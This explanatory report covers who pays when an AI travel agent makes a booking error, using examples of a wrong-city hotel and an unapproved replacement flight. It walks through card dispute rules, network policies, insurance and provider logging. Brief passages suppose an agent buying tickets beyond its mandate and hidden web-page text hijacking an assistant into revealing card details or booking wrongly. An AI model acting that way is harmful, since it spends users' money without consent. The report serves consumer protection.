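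The seller has usually done nothing wrong, but it can often undo the mistake at very little cost. A hotel that gets a room back four weeks before the stay will probably sell it again. California requires hotels and booking sites to allow free cancellation within 24 hours of booking if the guest books at least 72 hours before check-in. The law covers only places to stay in California, so it would help a traveller whose assistant booked a room in Ontario, California, instead of Ontario, Canada, but it doesn't help Ruth in Florida. Hotels can object that they give a discount because the guest can't cancel, and that agents might reserve rooms all over a city and drop them the next day. The 72-hour limit and a cap on simultaneous bookings would deal with much of that.

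The best arrangement probably combines all three. The seller should allow a day to cancel unless the stay is imminent. After that, the provider should pay for misreadings and tampering, unless the traveller approved a screen that clearly named the place. Ruth should pay when a careful person would also have misunderstood her instruction.

The law doesn't yet work this way, so Ruth should write to the hotel as soon as she sees the word "Florida" and ask it to cancel or resell the room. Section 10 requires prompt notice, which would matter if a court read the section generously. The hotel is also more likely to agree while it still has time to find another guest.

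## Recovering the money and keeping the records that decide a dispute

The Florida hotel may agree to cancel Ruth's room. If it refuses, she can turn to the company behind her assistant, her card issuer, a regulator and finally a court, starting with the quickest and cheapest steps.

| Step | What she needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel within a free window | The booking reference and the seller's cancellation terms | Often 24 hours from booking |
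| 2. Ask the seller to cancel, refund or rebook | The confirmation, the error and what she wants instead | None fixed, but the seller has less time to resell the room or seat each day |
| 3. Claim from the provider | Her instruction, her mandate and proof of the extra cost | Whatever the provider's terms set |
| 4. Dispute the payment | The seller's refusal and the right type of claim | For US cards, 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the charge |
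| 5. Complain to a regulator or mediator | The company's final answer, or proof that it didn't reply | For the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, six months from the bank's final answer |
| 6. Go to a small-claims court | The company's legal name, a sum and the documents | Usually several years, but two for delay claims under the Montreal Convention |

She can't always finish one step before starting the next. If the provider takes eight weeks to reply, nearly all of the 60 days for a card dispute will have passed, so she should dispute the charge by about day 45 even if it hasn't replied. She should also ask the provider in writing on the first day to keep its logs, even though she may not need to claim from it.

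The US Department of Transportation takes complaints about airlines, which must send a full reply to a written complaint within 60 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about card issuers. The Federal Trade Commission collects reports but doesn't settle individual cases. In Britain, the ombudsman can order a bank to pay.

Small-claims courts in Ruth's home state of Colorado hear claims of up to $7,500, and those in England and Wales up to £10,000. A provider's terms may require arbitration, but arbitration clauses often allow small-claims cases. Ruth would still have to overcome the provider's liability cap.

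### Why an unwanted purchase can still count as authorised

Ruth never wanted a room in Florida, but under payment law the payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it lacked her authority to use the account.

For US debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" (eCFR). This excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until she tells her bank that the person no longer has permission. Ruth therefore probably loses, because either the assistant is only her tool and she made the payment herself, or the provider made it using access she had given it.

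FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, gives the example of an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. The consumer agreed to the access and objects only to what the agent did with it, and Regulation E has no category for that complaint. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Its members would have to pay for some of those mistakes if consumers were not liable, but the wording of the regulation supports its reading. Regulators have not yet applied that wording to AI agents.

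The credit card rules in Regulation Z are even broader on this point. Goodwin explains that a payment is authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limits.

Theft is different because the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treats a consumer who is tricked into sharing account details as not having given the fraudster access. If hidden text on a web page makes Ruth's assistant reveal her card number and a thief spends the money, the payment is unauthorised. But if the same text makes the assistant book a room in Florida, the assistant is using access she gave it, so her position is much weaker.

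### Card rules in the US, Britain and the EU

The usual protections against unauthorised payments therefore won't cover most agent errors, and the rules on other disputes matter more.

| | Unauthorised payment | Authorised agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | She pays at most $50 | She can dispute a service she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed |
| US debit card | For a lost or stolen card, $50 if she reports it within two business days, then up to $500, then no limit on later losses | No equivalent legal right, only the card network's own dispute process |
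| UK | She usually pays at most £35 and has up to 13 months to report it | For credit purchases over £100 and up to £30,000, the card company is liable if the seller broke the contract or misled her |
| EU | She usually pays at most €50 and has up to 13 months to report it | National law and the card network's process |

The limit on a debit cardholder's liability depends on how quickly she tells her bank. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) describes a case in which a thief takes a card on 1 January and the owner knows at once but waits until 11 April to tell her bank. By then the thief has spent $1,100, and she may be liable for $900 of it.

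In the US, a credit card is the better choice for an agent because the cardholder can dispute a charge for a service the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Ruth has to send the issuer a written notice, and the issuer then has up to 90 days to resolve the dispute. She doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. This right would help if the Italian hotel had taken her money and cancelled. It is poorly suited to the Florida room, because the hotel is ready to provide exactly what her assistant ordered.

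Ruth might still win in practice. Goodwin expects unhappy customers to claim that an agent's poor choice was a failure to deliver, and expects sellers to bear the loss. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the money back from the seller's bank, and the seller has to prove its case to keep the payment. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), sellers often lack that proof for agent orders because the device and browsing data belong to the agent's provider. But Ruth should tell her issuer that the agent made an error and the hotel refused to cancel. If she claims not to recognise the charge, the hotel may produce a record of her instruction, which would damage her case.

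Goodwin's hardest example is a flight that meets every limit the traveller set but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags before the next flight. The airline sold a valid ticket and the agent followed its instructions, yet the trip may be impossible. If both flights are on one ticket, the airline normally has to rebook her when she misses the second, so the card dispute matters mainly when the agent bought two separate tickets.

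Section 75 of the UK Consumer Credit Act makes the card company liable for the seller's failures, so it doesn't help if only the AI agent made the mistake. It usually wouldn't help against the AI agent's provider either, because a £20 subscription falls below the £100 minimum. An intermediary can also break the link between card company and seller that the section requires. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5892400* concerns a man who bought several flights through a booking agent in June 2025 and couldn't complete the trip because he couldn't get a visa at one stop. He said the booking agent should have warned him. The ombudsman treated the card company as a provider of financial services, not of the flights, and considered what a chargeback or a section 75 claim could have recovered.

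In the UK and the EU, a payer can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if she approved a payment without knowing the exact amount and the seller then took more than she could reasonably have expected. That could help when an agent overspends on an open-ended permission, but not when it books a room in the wrong country at the expected price. Visa links agent payments in its European programme to a passkey and the user's explicit instruction, which will make it harder for her to argue that she didn't consent.

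### New network rules and guarantees

According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. Providers must get her consent, buy only within the criteria she set and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules don't create a separate dispute process for agent purchases.

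This rule may hurt Ruth less than it seems to, because network rules can't take away her legal rights. Benton notes that a bank can't use an agreement to increase a consumer's liability for unauthorised debit payments. The rule mostly confirms that an agent's mistake isn't fraud. Visa executive Jack Forestell told Global News that Visa would still ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a harder case, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle".

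Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them this spring, though Mastercard has separate agent programmes. Worldpay, a payment processor, says no liability shift exists yet for agent purchases. When an agent authenticates properly and uses a valid token, the card issuer generally bears the cost of fraud. This doesn't determine who pays for a misunderstanding.

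American Express has gone furthest towards covering agent errors. It announced a purchase protection scheme in April (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as still to come. It would cover US cardholders who use a registered agent, provided that the agent sends American Express the purchase intent the cardholder approved. The cardholder would first have to try to return the purchase where possible. The scheme would then cover the full transaction and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

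Under those terms, Ruth's claim would depend heavily on how she worded her request. "A hotel in Naples, Italy, for up to $700" is easy to check against a booking in Florida. American Express may refuse claims that depend on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice", so a complaint that the hotel wasn't quiet would probably fail. Her original request said only "Naples", which might not be enough either.

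Other companies offer records but no guarantee. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet allow it to share records of a purchase, but OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. Luitel (2026) makes the same complaint about Google in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, saying that its protocol can trace a purchase but doesn't help if the user didn't approve it.

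Paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, is riskier still. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, Coinbase's payment system for agents, has no chargeback process. A traveller is better off giving her agent a credit card.

### Does travel insurance cover it?

Ordinary travel insurance probably won't pay for an agent's mistake. Policies typically cover a list of events, such as illness, severe weather or a lost bag, and a wrong booking usually isn't one of them. Many also exclude errors by whoever arranged the trip. No mainstream policy seems to name AI agent error as a covered event.

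The main exception is "cancel for any reason" cover, which some US insurers sell as an expensive extra. It typically repays 50% to 75% of non-refundable costs, so Ruth might recover $310 to $465 of her $620 room. Buyers usually have to purchase it within two or three weeks of their first trip payment and cancel at least 48 hours before departure.

A provider can insure itself against claims, but the policy pays only if the provider is liable to the traveller. Users have no general guarantee of repayment after an AI agent's error, though they may have a contract claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports on researchers who go slightly too far in arguing that nobody currently has to repay the user, and who propose a protection scheme to fill the gap.

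### A $420 flight and a $740 replacement

Suppose Ruth has a one-way ticket from Denver to Chicago that cost $420. On the day of travel, the airline cancels the flight and offers her a seat that evening at no extra charge. Her agent buys a $740 seat on another airline's afternoon flight. Her card now shows charges of $1,160 for one trip.

| What the record shows | What the first airline owes | Left in dispute |
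|---|---|---|
| The agent declined the evening flight | A $420 refund | $320 |
| Nobody answered the offer | A $420 refund if she turns the flight down in time | $320 |
| The agent accepted the evening flight | The flight, but no refund | Up to $740 |

If the agent declined the offer, the refund rules give Ruth her $420 back, but she has still paid $320 more than she planned. No federal rule makes the first airline pay that difference, and the second airline doesn't owe it because it sold her a seat and flew her there. Whether the provider owes it depends on her mandate. If the mandate allowed a replacement for up to $800, the agent did what she asked and she should bear the $320. If it required her approval for any new purchase, she has a good claim against the provider for the $320, though the provider may argue that the earlier arrival was worth something.

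If the agent accepted, she has two valid tickets and can use only one. She could take the evening flight and try to cancel the $740 ticket, but the US 24-hour rule doesn't cover a flight that leaves the same day. She could fly in the afternoon instead and lose the $420 seat. Either way she has spent $740 more than the trip should have cost. But if she would have bought the afternoon flight anyway, she has lost only the $420 refund that the agent gave up.

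If only the airline's own chatbot recorded the "yes", Ruth can argue that she never accepted and is still owed the $420.

If the first airline owes her the $420 and doesn't pay on time, she has a strong case for disputing that charge with her card issuer as a service she never received. Her case against the $740 charge is weak, since that flight operated and the order probably counts as hers. She shouldn't dispute it before she travels, because the second airline might cancel the ticket.

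The result would be different for a €420 flight within Europe and a €740 replacement. Taking the refund generally ends the airline's duty to find her another flight, so the airline would not owe her the €320 difference. European Commission guidance makes an exception if the airline refunds her without offering a choice between a refund and another flight. She may also be due €250 in compensation for the late cancellation, which would cover most of the difference. From October 2027, the new EU right to buy a replacement at the airline's expense could cover the €740 ticket, but not if the agent bought it within minutes.

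### What the provider should log

Whether $320 or $740 is in dispute could depend on one line in the log:

- 1:02 p.m. The airline cancels the flight and offers a seat at 7:40 p.m.
- 1:04 p.m. The agent clicks a button on the airline's page.
- 1:06 p.m. The agent buys the $740 ticket.

If the button was labelled "continue", the agent may have accepted the evening flight without realising it. The log has to include the page as the airline sent it and the airline's reply, because the agent's summary might contain only "checked options". A provider needs eight kinds of record for disputes like this.

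| Record | What to keep | The dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Her exact words, and what else the agent knew, such as her flight to Rome | Was the request vague, or did the agent misread it? |
| Mandate | The version in force, with its signature and expiry | Did the agent exceed its limits? |
| Options shown | The seller's results, their order and any commission | Did the agent steer her to a worse deal? |
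| Fare rules | The seller's text at the moment of purchase | Was the ticket refundable? |
| Tool calls | Every request and reply with its time, including retries | Who cancelled, accepted or bought twice? |
| Confirmations | The screen she saw and how she answered | Did she approve the mistake? |
| Escalation time | When the problem arose, when the agent asked for help and when someone accepted the case | Did a delay lose the seat? |
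| Who took over | The person or desk, and when the agent stopped acting | Did the agent or a clerk make the change? |

Goodwin advises providers that the record must establish what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, so a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough. For the Florida room, a record that Ruth tapped "confirm" proves little unless it also shows the screen she saw.

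TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, notes that the records Visa requires show what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the request or why it chose one option over another. It suggests recording the agent's reasoning too. But an explanation that a model writes after a mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. The instruction and the options the model saw are more reliable, and another person can use them to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

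A provider has a stake in any dispute that its own log will decide, so it should send Ruth a readable copy after each purchase or change. It should also time-stamp and sign the entries so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

### How long to keep the records

Visa's 120 days run from the date the payment is processed, which works better for goods delivered soon after payment than for travel booked months ahead. If Ruth buys a ticket in January for a flight in August, the confirmation could be deleted in May, before she flies. A provider should count the retention period from the end of the trip.

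Keeping everything for years would create its own risks. A full log can reveal where Ruth sleeps, whom she travels with and what illness she has, and an agent that reads her mailbox may pick up much more. Someone who stole the logs could learn when her home is empty. EU and UK data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but lets them keep what they need for legal claims.

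One workable compromise is for the provider to keep the full log for six months after the trip, then keep only the eight records for that booking until two years after travel, which matches the time limit for Montreal Convention claims. A provider in England might justify keeping those eight records for six years, because customers there have that long to sue over a contract. Providers should delete passport numbers once nobody needs them for the trip, and keep only the mailbox messages the agent relied on, such as the cancellation notice. If someone disputes a booking, the provider should stop deleting that booking's records until the dispute ends.

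Privacy law can also help travellers get the evidence. In the EU and the UK, they can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and it normally has a month to reply. Colorado's privacy law gives Ruth a similar right against larger companies, which have 45 days to respond. She should send that request with her first complaint, because waiting 45 days for a reply leaves little time before the deadline for a card dispute.
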